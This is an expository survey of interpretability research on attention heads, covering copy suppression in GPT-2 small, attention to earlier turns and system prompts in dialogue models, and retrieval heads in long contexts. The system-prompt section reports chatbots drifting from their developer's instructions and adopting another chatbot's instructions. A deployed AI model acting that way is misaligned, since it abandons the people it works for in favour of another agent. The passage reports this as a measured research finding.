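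McDougall writes in *SERI MATS 2023 Streamlit pages*, the notes to the project's code, that a prediction must also be strong enough to draw the head's attention away from the first token, its attention sink.

### Why suppression improves calibration

A model is well calibrated if the words it gives a 70% chance come next about 70% of the time. A word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, but several heads copying the same word can make the model overconfident by pushing that word's probability too high.

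Overconfidence raises the model's average loss because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Raising a word's probability from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by about 0.10 if the word is right. If it is wrong, the loss rises by about 2.3, because the other words' total probability falls from 10% to 1%. The extra confidence lowers the average loss only if the word is right more than 96% of the time.

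Most heads in GPT-2 small concentrate probability on fewer words, but L10H7 spreads it over more. By McDougall and colleagues' measure, L10H7 also reduces overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. Yet they report that removing its direct effect moved the model from overconfident to underconfident, the opposite of what one would expect. They do not explain the discrepancy.

McDougall and colleagues leave open why the head formed. It may have developed to improve calibration, or to correct crude copying by earlier heads, with calibration improving as a result. It may also offset a tendency to predict the current word again, which arises when a model uses one matrix for both input and output. That tendency cannot fully explain copy suppression, because weaker copy-suppression heads also exist in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

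### Self-repair without a spare part

Copy suppression also explains part of self-repair, in which later components compensate for one that a researcher has removed. When the name movers in the indirect-object circuit are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly before L10H7 acts. L10H7 and the other negative name mover, L11H10, then attend to "Mary" less and suppress it less, which offsets some of the drop in the prediction.

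To measure this, McDougall and colleagues recorded each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). A component's share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}.$$

A head that goes from −1.5 to −0.5 contributes 1 point of repair, even though it still favours the wrong name. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the repair. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which respond in the opposite way. The name movers' output normally makes these backup heads attend less to the name, so they copy it more once that output is gone.

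A separate intervention confirmed that the negative heads depend on the name movers. When the researchers replaced the name movers' signal to these heads with one from sentences about other people, L10H7's preference for attending to the right name over the wrong one fell to 0.08, and L11H10's fell to 0.0006. Ablating the name movers changes L10H7's input but not the rule it follows. Because L10H7 then suppresses the name less, an ablation can understate how much a copying head contributes, even in a model with no backup heads.

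### When the prompt contradicts a fact

The same two heads matter when a prompt contains a false statement. In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In 96% of cases, the model assigned a higher probability to the false answer (here "Google") than to the true one ("Apple").

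Several heads that copy names in the indirect-object task, including L9H6 and L9H9, promoted "Google" here. L10H7 and L11H10 supplied 33% and 37% of the total contribution against it. All four heads attend strongly to "Google", so an attention map alone does not show that two of them make it less likely. When L10H7 attends strongly to a word, the model was usually about to repeat it.

Removing both negative heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share from 4% to about 50%. Ortu and colleagues noted that the heads lower the logit of "Google" rather than raise that of "Apple".

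Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that GPT-2 small's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, even without the false statement. They therefore repeated the experiment with only the facts it predicted correctly. They also tried replacing the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:".

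| Prompt | Attention of the two heads | True answer | False answer | Another word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Normal | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Multiplied by five | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Normal | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | Multiplied by five | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

When the prompt was phrased as a question, amplifying the heads removed 1,996 false answers but added only 593 true ones. The other false answers became other words, as expected if the heads suppress a copied word without recalling the fact. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* also attributes the rise in true answers to general copy suppression. Rephrasing the prompt as a question, without amplifying the heads, produced about the same proportion of true answers as amplifying them with the original wording.

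The effect also varied by topic. True answers came to outrank false ones mainly in prompts about cars, computers and telecoms, where product names often include the maker's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". In most other categories, false answers still ranked higher.

### Other tasks and larger models

Copy suppression probably explains why some heads found by Olsson and colleagues attend like induction heads but make the repeated word less likely. If a text mentions "Barack Obama" and then "Barack" again, induction heads predict "Obama", and a copy-suppression head can then attend to the earlier "Obama" and lower its logit. Across several families of models, heads that suppressed names in the indirect-object task tended to suppress repeated random tokens too. L10H7 was the strongest on both tests in the comparison in the first version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues,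 2023).

Single heads seem to matter less in larger models. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppression heads in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but their direct effects were much smaller, and there was no clear division in the indirect-object task between heads that promote the name and heads that suppress it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues switched off the main head behind the false answers and, separately, amplified the two heads that most favoured the true ones. Either change raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. More heads may share the work in these models, or a head's direct effect on the logits may be a poor way to find the ones that matter.

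## Conversation: attention to earlier turns in dialogue models

Most experiments described so far used single sentences or short passages. A conversation is usually longer, has at least two participants, and may return to something written many turns earlier. GPT-2 needed very little change to become a dialogue model.

### From GPT-2 to DialoGPT

DialoGPT, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) of Microsoft present in *DIALOGPT*, has the same architecture as GPT-2. For training data they followed chains of replies on Reddit from the first post to the last, which gave them 147 million conversations after filtering. They joined the turns of each conversation into one long text and trained the model to predict it token by token. If the history takes up the first $m$ tokens and the reply $T$ runs from there to token $N$, the probability of the reply is

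$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}),$$

where $S$ is the history. This is how GPT-2 handles any other text. The model has no separate record of the conversation, so an earlier turn can affect the reply only if attention heads carry information forward from it, either directly or by way of the positions in between.

DialoGPT benefited from earlier training on ordinary text, especially at its smallest size. NIST measures overlap with human replies and gives less credit for uninformative phrases. On this measure, the smallest model scored 2.39 when it started from GPT-2's weights and 1.23 when it started from scratch. The largest scored 2.84 and 2.52, respectively.

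Training did not guarantee that DialoGPT would use the conversation history. Models of this kind tend to produce bland replies that would fit almost any conversation. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues generated 16 replies and used a second model, trained to predict the history from the reply, to pick the one that best matched the history. DialoGPT also had little training on distant context, because Zhang and colleagues discarded examples of more than 200 words.

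### How attention divides between turns

In *TurnGPT*, Ekstedt and Skantze (2020) trained the smallest GPT-2 to predict when a speaker will stop, which a voice assistant needs to know to answer promptly without interrupting. They put a token naming the speaker at the start of every turn and added a speaker vector to the word and position vectors. The probability the model gives a speaker token is its estimate of how likely the current turn is to be over. They also removed punctuation and capital letters, which spoken language doesn't have.

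TurnGPT had a balanced accuracy of 82% on spontaneous speech and 91% on written social dialogue, compared with 75% and 83% for a recurrent network. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on turn endings and its accuracy on all other positions. Starting TurnGPT from DialoGPT instead of GPT-2 made almost no difference.

To see how much the model attended to earlier turns, Ekstedt and Skantze took points where the speaker really did change and the model had given this a probability above 0.2. They added up the attention on each of the last five turns, including the current one, and rescaled the totals to sum to one:

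$$\text{share of turn } k = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{turn } k} a_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in \text{last five turns}} a_{ij}}.$$

The current turn received about 70% of the attention on average, and the four turns before it shared the other 30%. If attention were spread evenly across five turns of equal length, each would receive 20%.

Ekstedt and Skantze did not report results for individual heads, so the average could hide a few that read almost entirely from earlier turns. A 70% share of the attention is also not the same as a 70% share of the information, because positions in the current turn also hold information that heads in earlier layers copied from previous turns.

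They also used integrated gradients, a method that gives each input word a positive or negative score for its effect on a prediction. It moves gradually from a neutral input $x'$ to the real one $x$ and adds up how strongly the prediction $F$ responds along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\beta.$$

Ekstedt and Skantze used a token for an unknown word as their neutral input. Across 1,000 turn endings, words in the current turn mostly raised the predicted chance of a change of speaker, while earlier turns tended to lower it. An attention map could not have shown this difference, because attention weights are never negative. They suggest that earlier turns help the model recognise when a grammatically complete sentence is not yet a complete answer, but they did not test this.

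The clearest evidence that TurnGPT uses earlier turns came from withholding them. Accuracy improved as the model received more of the preceding turns, and the largest drop came when it received none. In one invented example, a speaker asks "when will you meet again" and the other begins the reply with "tomorrow". The model assigns a much higher probability to the reply being finished when it has the question, because without it "tomorrow" looks like the start of a longer sentence. The earlier turn therefore makes a change of speaker more likely in this example, whereas in the gradient analysis earlier turns made it less likely on average. Part of the drop in accuracy may have come from presenting the middle of a conversation as if it were the beginning.

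Other dialogue transformers also attend more to recent text, though the size of the effect depends on what is measured. In *A Model-Agnostic Data Manipulation Method for Persona-based Dialogue Generation*, Cao, Bi and colleagues (2022) studied a model that generates replies consistent with a short character description. In its last layer, attention per token was 45% higher on the latest utterance in the history than on the others. With five utterances of equal length, the latest would get about 27% of the attention. This is much lower than TurnGPT's 70%, but that figure was for the turn still in progress, while Cao and colleagues measured attention to completed turns. Unlike GPT-2, their model also has separate parts for processing the history and generating the reply.

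Because of this result, Cao and colleagues created simpler training examples with only the latest utterance and one sentence about the character. A GPT-2 model trained only on these examples predicted replies in full conversations much worse than one trained on the originals, so some of the removed text was evidently useful. However, the simpler examples shortened the character description as well as the history, which may account for some of the drop in performance.

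### Induction heads in conversations between models

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, examined specific heads rather than averages. They had three copies of a language model talk to one another for 200 to 1,000 rounds without a set topic. The models kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon settled into a narrow range. Kong and colleagues suspected that induction heads contributed to this by retrieving what was already common in the conversation.

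They identified induction heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the usual test on repeated random tokens. They then ran finished transcripts through the model and looked for tokens that had occurred earlier with more than one continuation. For example, "shared" might usually come before "purpose" in a conversation but sometimes before "memory". When "shared" appeared again, they compared attention to earlier cases of "purpose" with attention to matched cases of "memory".

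The four strongest induction heads gave an average of 0.214 of their attention to the usual continuation and 0.129 to the controls. The usual continuation received more attention than the controls in 95% of the rounds analysed. Across 759 cases, its logit was also 3.92 higher on average than those of the alternatives, and it was the model's top prediction 61% of the time. Rounds with a larger difference in attention tended to have a larger difference in logits (a correlation of 0.62), although the reported p-value implies there were only about 20 rounds.

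This is still a correlation, because Kong and colleagues did not ablate any heads. At least two other explanations are possible. A repetitive conversation gives induction heads more matches to attend to, so the narrowing could be causing their activity. And a word's usual continuation in one conversation is often its usual continuation in English generally, which other parts of the model would promote anyway. Llama only processed existing transcripts, so its heads could not have influenced what came next.

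Another experiment by Kong and colleagues makes simple copying a less likely explanation for the narrowing. As Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated text, they penalised candidate words that resembled something from the previous three rounds. The conversations used more varied vocabulary but did not cover a wider range of meaning. The penalty acts on the final choice of words and does not alter the heads, so it would still be worth ablating the induction heads during a live conversation.

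### Shuffling and deleting the history

A behavioural test checks whether changing the history changes the reply, without examining where the model attends. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, trained several small models on normal conversations and then damaged the history at test time. They measured the effect on perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss on the real reply. If a model ignored the history, its perplexity would not change.

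The table gives the results for a transformer with two layers and two heads per layer. DailyDialog consists of everyday conversations. In Persona Chat, two people get to know each other, and in MutualFriends, two people have to work out which friend they have in common.

| Change to the history | DailyDialog | Persona Chat | MutualFriends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity) | 28.73 | 40.78 | 10.63 |
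| Shuffle the words within every turn | +0.15 | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| Shuffle the order of the turns | +0.82 | +1.22 | +1.06 |
| Remove the first turn | +0.27 | −0.1 | +0.12 |
| Remove the last turn | +2.43 | +1.59 | +0.81 |
| Keep only the last turn | +3.28 | +1.90 | +20.11 |

Scrambling the words in every sentence made almost no difference to the transformer, which suggests that it treated the history as little more than a collection of words. A recurrent network with attention was more sensitive, and the scrambling raised its perplexity on DailyDialog by 2.82. Sankar and colleagues concluded that the models used far less of the history than was available.

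The models depended less on earlier turns in small talk than in MutualFriends, where keeping only the last turn almost tripled the perplexity. Removing only the last turn did much less harm. Dependence on earlier turns therefore varies with the task, and an average over casual conversation would understate it for tasks like MutualFriends. These models were also tiny by later standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

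Attention weights could not have revealed the models' insensitivity to word order, because a head can attend strongly to a turn and copy the same information whether or not the words are in a sensible order. When deleting a turn changes nothing, a behavioural test can't show whether the model ignored the turn or found the same information elsewhere. Perplexity can also hide a dependence that affects only one or two words of the reply, such as a name.

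More recent models seem to have a different problem. Laban and colleagues' 2025 study of multi-turn conversations found that models become less reliable when the user spreads the details of a task over several turns. According to Kong and colleagues' summary, this is partly because models make assumptions and attempt an answer too early, which then influences their later replies. Such a model uses the history but gives too much weight to its own earlier guesses. Measuring total attention to earlier turns would not distinguish attention to those guesses from attention to the user's requirements.

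### Attention to the system prompt

A system prompt is the instructions that a developer puts at the start of a conversation, such as "Always reply in French". Chatbots often stop following these instructions as a conversation goes on, even though the text is still in their context. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured this by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. At each round, the researchers replaced the user's message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program, for example one that estimates how likely the text is to be French.

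In conversation with another chatbot, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted noticeably from its instructions within eight rounds. It also began to follow the other chatbot's instructions, which it could only have picked up from that chatbot's messages.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked attention to the system prompt in the smaller LLaMA2-7B. They present results for one head, the 11th in the 24th layer, over 12 conversations. Its attention to the system prompt stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the head had spread its attention evenly over a growing text, the decline would have been smooth.

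They acknowledge that this only shows drift and fading attention occurring together, so they tried raising the attention. If $\pi$ is the total weight on the system prompt, their method, split-softmax, changes that total to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1:

$$a'_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\, a_j & \text{if token } j \text{ is in the system prompt,} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\, a_j & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

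If $k = 0.5$, for example, a total weight of 0.25 becomes 0.5, and the weights on all other tokens shrink by a third. Applying this to every head in LLaMA2-chat-70B made the model follow its instructions more closely, but it lost some accuracy on a test of general knowledge. For the same loss of accuracy, the method did at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt during the conversation.

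This shows that attention to the prompt affects whether the model follows it, but it is weaker evidence that fading attention causes the drift, because extra attention might help whatever the cause. Split-softmax performed best relative to repetition early in the conversation, and repetition worked better later. If fading attention were the only cause, one might expect a method designed to reverse it to have its biggest advantage late, when the most attention has been lost.

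Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how much of a prompt remains in the residual stream instead of how much attention it gets. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same passage of human-written text, and compared the streams at matching positions. Because the text after the prompt was identical, any difference had to come from the prompt. After $t$ tokens the difference had shrunk roughly in proportion to

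$$t^{-\alpha}.$$

Beyond the first few layers, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, so 20–28% of the difference is left when the text is ten times as long. The difference between two unrelated sentences started larger than the difference between two sentences that varied by a single word, but it faded about as fast.

Xiang attributes the fading mainly to dilution. After $t$ more tokens, a head that attends evenly to everything gives a prompt of $P$ tokens a $P/(P+t)$ share of its attention. For a 28-token prompt, that share is half after 28 more tokens and less than 3% after 1,000. Heads can also get information about the prompt indirectly, from later tokens that carry traces of it, but training suppresses most of this. Adding a bonus to the prompt's attention scores to cancel the dilution stopped or reversed the fading.

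Xiang's explanation doesn't obviously fit the head that Li and colleagues examined, whose attention held steady within each reply. The two results may be compatible, because Xiang's passages came from Wikipedia and had no turns, and one head may not behave like the whole model. Xiang also warns that attention weights are misleading here, because attention sinks form at the start of the text, where the prompt is.

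In multi-turn conversations, Xiang tried increasing the bonus as the text grew. The models tended to follow their instructions better, but a constant bonus of the same average size worked just as well. The benefit therefore came from more overall attention to the instruction, not from offsetting the decline in attention. As a side effect, the models began to echo the instruction in their replies.

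A prompt can continue to affect a conversation through the chatbot's earlier replies, even after its direct influence has faded. If a chatbot has been told to answer in French and has done so five times, those answers make it more likely to continue in French. Li and colleagues' behavioural scores include this indirect effect, while Xiang's method excludes it by holding the text fixed.

### Heads that follow one speaker

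None of these studies identifies heads that keep track of who said what. The closest causal study, *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026), tested three audio language models, each of which combines a text model with a component that processes sound. The models were given audio of six people reading aloud one after another and had to describe what one of those people was talking about. They picked the right person in only 6–16% of trials, no better than guessing.

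Das looked for heads whose attention moved to a different part of the recording when the question named a different speaker. In the top 100 heads, Das then raised the attention scores for one speaker's segment and lowered them for the other five. With this change, the models described the chosen speaker in 91–99% of trials.

Many of these heads did not depend on sound. Das repeated the search with six written passages and a text-only model, either the one inside the audio model or a closely related one. When applied to the audio models, the top 100 heads from that search selected the chosen speaker in 81–95% of trials. A random set of 100 heads from similar layers did so in 12.5%, 15% and 45% of trials in the three models.

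Selecting heads by the total attention they gave to the relevant segment was less reliable. In one model, Ultravox, this produced a list that shared only four heads with the first, and steering with it succeeded in 1.7% of trials, compared with 99% for the first list. The heads in the two lists were at very different depths in the network, which may explain some of the gap.

Das's experiment shows that forcing these heads to attend to one segment is enough to determine the answer, but not that the heads normally track speakers. The intervention was also drastic. In Ultravox, more than 80% of the attention that the chosen segment gained came from the question and the attention sink, and little from the other speakers. Each person also spoke in one unbroken stretch, so a head could succeed by finding the fourth segment without representing who was speaking. In a real conversation, the same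 two people alternate and refer to what the other has said.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in dialogues about images, zeroing certain heads in the middle layers lowered the probability of the right word more than zeroing random heads did. The experiment was about how models connect words with what they refer to, not about speakers.

Causal studies of individual heads in conversation seem to be rare, and most of what researchers know about heads in GPT-2 comes from single prompts. Some of these findings may carry over to dialogue models, since chat training appears to leave retrieval heads, which copy details from distant text, largely in place. But a name mover head that copies "Mary" from earlier in a sentence may not do the same when Mary was last mentioned ten turns ago and both speakers have mentioned other people since.

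## Retrieval heads: finding one sentence in a long context

Recent models can often repeat a detail word for word from thousands of tokens earlier in a long conversation. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced this ability to a small group of attention heads, which they called retrieval heads. They found them in every model they tested, across four model families and at sizes of 6 billion parameters or more.

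### The needle test and the retrieval score

Wu and colleagues used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one out-of-place sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and then asks about it. One needle advises visitors to San Francisco to "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day". The researchers checked by hand that a model could not answer the questions from memory. They ran about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten positions in each text.

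As the model wrote its answer, they recorded which token each head attended to most. A head gets credit for copying a token if its strongest attention falls inside the needle, on the same token that the model is writing. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies,

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}.$$

Suppose the needle is only the ten quoted words and each word is one token. When the model writes "sandwich", a head gets credit only if it attends to "sandwich" in the needle more than to anything else in the text. A head that does this for nine of the ten words scores 0.9, and one that does it only for "Dolores" scores 0.1. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over all the tests and called it a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

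Between 3% and 6% of heads passed this threshold, depending on the model. Fewer than 1% scored above 0.5, and between 45% and 73% never copied anything from the needle.

An induction head could also do well on this test. Once the model has written "eat a", an induction head attends to "sandwich", the word that followed "eat a" earlier. The first word of the answer is harder to find because a head can use only the question to locate it. The score also has the same weakness as the induction score, because it measures where a head attends and not what the head writes.

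### Removing the retrieval heads

Ablation shows that the model depends on these heads. Wu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on long texts. When they removed the 20 highest-scoring heads, about 2% of the model's 1,024, accuracy on the needle test was 63.6%, compared with 94.7% when they removed 20 random heads. Removing more than 50 retrieval heads brought accuracy below 50%.

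The damaged model still wrote fluent sentences. At first it left out part of the answer, such as the sandwich or the park. With more heads removed, it invented answers, such as recommending the Golden Gate Bridge. In those cases the retrieval heads attended mainly to the first tokens of the text, the usual attention sink, which suggests they had not found the needle.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) found an even clearer result using needles containing a random five-character passphrase. Removing 87 heads from OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy from 100% to zero on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, while removing 87 random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 58 heads reduced accuracy only to 58%.

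Bayram used a quick method to find the heads, based on where each one attends just before the answer. The results were compared with those of a stricter method, closer to that of Wu and colleagues. Of the heads found by either method, both methods found 47% in OLMo-2 and only 22% in Qwen2.5. The ablations therefore show that a list contains heads the model needs, but not that it contains all of them.

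Chat training leaves retrieval heads mostly unchanged. Scores for all heads in the base and chat versions of Qwen1.5-14B had a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between Llama 2 7B and its long-text version was 0.84. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 0.6 billion parameters. One design averaged four retrieval heads at the end of its main training and seven after a further stage, and it kept all of the original ones.

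Correlations between different families were close to zero, but this is only weak evidence about whether their heads work alike. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect L16H19 in one model to match L16H19 in another.

### Question answering and step-by-step reasoning

Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on questions about recent news articles, which the model could not have memorised. They also used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. The model answered the GSM8K and MMLU questions either directly or after writing out its reasoning. The table gives the F1 score for the news questions and accuracy for the others.

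| Task | No heads removed | 50 retrieval heads | 100 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 55.7 | 47.5 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| MMLU, with reasoning | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, direct answer | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |

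The news questions give the clearest result, since removing random heads made almost no difference. Removing 100 random heads more than halved the GSM8K reasoning score, so only part of the drop to 2.0 after removing retrieval heads is specific to those heads. Direct answers to GSM8K can't be used for comparison because the model got almost none right before any heads were removed.

MMLU is a better test of whether reasoning depends on retrieval. Removing retrieval heads hardly changed accuracy when the model answered directly, but reduced it to about the level of guessing when the model reasoned first. A model that reasons in steps must keep copying details from the question and from what it has already written. In one GSM8K problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Without 100 of its retrieval heads, the model wrote about six sessions of one sprint each and answered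 360 metres instead of 540.

### A fixed set or a changing one

Wu and colleagues found that only some retrieval heads are active in every test. In Llama-2-7B-80K, 12 heads copied at least one token every time, while others responded only to certain phrases, such as the one about the sandwich or the one about the park. This would explain why removing some heads left the model with half an answer.

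In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this variation token by token. At each step, they scored a head 1 if it met the copying condition and 0 otherwise. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were active at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 were active at least once while the model wrote its answer.

They compared the active heads $A$ with the fixed top 20, $F$, using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either:

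$$J = \frac{|A \cap F|}{|A \cup F|}.$$

The average was 0.35, and it fell to 0.12 when Lin and colleagues extended the fixed list to 100 heads. They concluded that the active heads do not simply rotate within a somewhat larger fixed pool.

In this model, most of the retrieval seems to rotate among about 100 heads, while the rest of the 238 take part only occasionally. The similarity had to fall as the list grew, because 13 active heads can't make up more than 13% of a list of 100. The combined set is also at least as large as the fixed list, so an average similarity of 0.35 for the top 20 means that the list included, on average, at least seven of the 13 active heads. The average for the top 100 (0.1236 before rounding) means that the longer list included at least 12.

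Lin and colleagues have better evidence that it matters which heads are active at a given moment. At each step they ran the model normally, noted the active heads, discarded the token, and generated a new one without those heads. Llama-3.1-8B then failed the needle test at almost every text length and needle position. Removing the same number of heads from the top of the fixed list did much less damage. Some heads from the fixed top 20 became active when others were missing, but they could not make up for the loss. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 active heads had been removed.

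This comparison favours the changing set because that set always includes the heads attending to the right token, whereas removing a short fixed list leaves some of them active. Bayram's list of 87 heads was also fixed, but removing those heads stopped OLMo-2 from finding any passphrase.

Lin and colleagues also tested the idea on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They used five heads to choose which parts of the text the model could use as it generated its answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing new heads as the answer progressed gave an F1 score of 0.559, against 0.510 for five fixed heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed heads did better (0.539 against 0.499), and in three other models the difference was less than 0.02.

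### Finding a passage without copying it

A head earns no retrieval score for finding the right passage if the model answers in different words. If the text includes "the shop opens at noon" and the model answers "12 p.m.", a head that attended to "noon" throughout would score zero. Wu and colleagues argued that the heads they identified also help with paraphrasing, but supported this with only a few examples.

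Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, proposed a score that ignores the wording of the answer. It measures how much attention a head gives to the relevant passage $d$ while the model reads the question $q$:

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in d} a_{ij}.$$

They used this score and 70 realistic questions about long chat histories to choose heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Only eight of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by the original score. Removing the new 32 made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while removing the original 32 did much less harm. This is surprising because the original score selects heads using the needle test.

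Zhang and colleagues changed both the score and the data, so they tested the two changes separately. They used 16 heads at a time to pick out the relevant parts of a chat history. Heads chosen by the original method found 81.5% of them. Applying the new score to the same needle test raised this to 83.4%, and using realistic questions as well raised it to 85.6%. Random heads found 59.8%. On a collection of search tasks, the new score accounted for most of the improvement.

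The new score still measures only attention, and Zhang and colleagues say they do not fully understand why these heads work so well. *HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at a similar group, the 16 heads in Llama-3.1-8B that attend most to the answer when given only the words of the question. Removing them lowered the model's score on a set of long-text tasks from 82.5 to 54.4. The median score after removing each of 23 random sets of heads from the same layers was 79.3.

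These heads worked mostly by matching words. On repeated random tokens, their average induction score was 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the model's other heads. When a word from the question also appeared in the text, they gave 9% of their attention to the tokens just after it, while other heads gave 0.4%. The equivalent heads in Qwen2.5-7B attended to the matching word itself.

Word matching fails when the evidence comes in a chain. In one task, a value passes from one variable to another through five statements, and the question shares a word only with the first. When Ma and colleagues used the heads to select 2,048 tokens for the model to reread, the selection never included all five statements. Adding the missing statements to a selection of the same size raised the score from 35.8 to 98.8 on texts of 128,000 tokens, which shows that the model could follow the chain when it had all five.

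### A shared word or a description

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) tested what happens when the question and the passage share no important words. Oskin hid a seven-digit code under a label, along with three similar codes under other labels. The question either used the label itself or described it. For example, the label "cat" might be described as "the pet".

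The table shows how often each model gave the right code. "Far back" means 32,000 tokens for Mistral-7B and 128,000 for the two Llama models.

| Model | Description, 1,000 tokens back | Description, 5,000 tokens back | Description, far back | Same word, far back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 63% | 7% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 44% | 9% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 84% | 0% | 94% |

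The texts that tested descriptions included a worked example of such a question. Without it, the two smaller models did slightly better at long range, at 11% and 16%, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at 3,000 tokens fell from 60.5% to 8.6%. Even at short range, then, its success with descriptions depended heavily on the prompt.

The usual needle test would not reveal this problem. The question about San Francisco repeats most of the wording that introduces the answer, and Bayram's question repeats the exact phrase "the secret passphrase". A high score on such tests shows that a model can find a distant sentence by matching its wording.

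Having the model first write down what the description refers to largely solves the problem. When Oskin did this, accuracy on distant passages rose from 11% to 69% for Mistral-7B and from 16% to 75% for Llama-3.1-8B. When given the correct name, Llama-3.1-8B found the code in all 59 cases, so it could reach the distant passage but needed a word to match.

Ma and colleagues found that retrieval heads failed less completely on NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the needle share no words. With retrieval heads used to select what to reread, Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.8 on texts of 8,000 tokens and 5.5 on texts of 128,000. An ordinary word search scored 9.0 and 0.3 at those lengths. The heads evidently respond to some connections in meaning, though not reliably over long distances.

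### How a distant match works

Models such as Mistral and Llama do not add position vectors to the residual stream as GPT-2 does. They use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which divide each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle that grows with its position. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ then has the form

$$s_{ij} \propto \sum_{p} r_p \cos\big(\omega_p (i-j) + \phi_p\big),$$

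where $r_p$ and $\phi_p$ depend on the content of the query and key, and $\omega_p$ is the speed at which pair $p$ rotates. In Mistral-7B, the fastest pair completes a turn every six tokens and the slowest every five million. A slow pair gives nearly the same result whether a matching word is 100 tokens back or 10,000.

Retrieval depends heavily on the slowest-turning pairs. Oskin found that the slowest 15 of Mistral-7B's 64 pairs supplied 59% of the score between a query and a distant key. When Bayram zeroed the slowest-turning 32 of the 128 numbers in each of OLMo-2's top 30 retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 18%. With 32 random numbers zeroed instead, accuracy was 98%.

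Retrieval also starts before the model writes its answer. Oskin kept Mistral-7B from seeing the passage that contained the code until a chosen point in the question. The model gave the right code in 75 of 81 cases when the passage became visible just before it read the label, but never when the passage became visible just after. The original retrieval score measures heads only while the model is writing, so it would miss heads that retrieve information at this earlier stage. This may partly explain why a score based on the question finds heads that matter more.

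Based on a survey of every head in Mistral-7B, Oskin identified the heads that do this copying as retrieval heads, but did not ablate any of them. The failure with descriptions is a failure of the whole model, so other components could be partly responsible.

### Competing passages

A head's attention weights sum to one, so other passages can take attention away from the right passage. Thousands of irrelevant tokens with very low scores barely change the right passage's share, but a few close matches can reduce it sharply.

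Liu (2026) tested this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* with sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." Qwen2.5-1.5B still got at least 96% of answers right when the sentence was surrounded by up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text. When Liu filled the same space with similar sentences, some giving codes for other things and some giving a different code for the river, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

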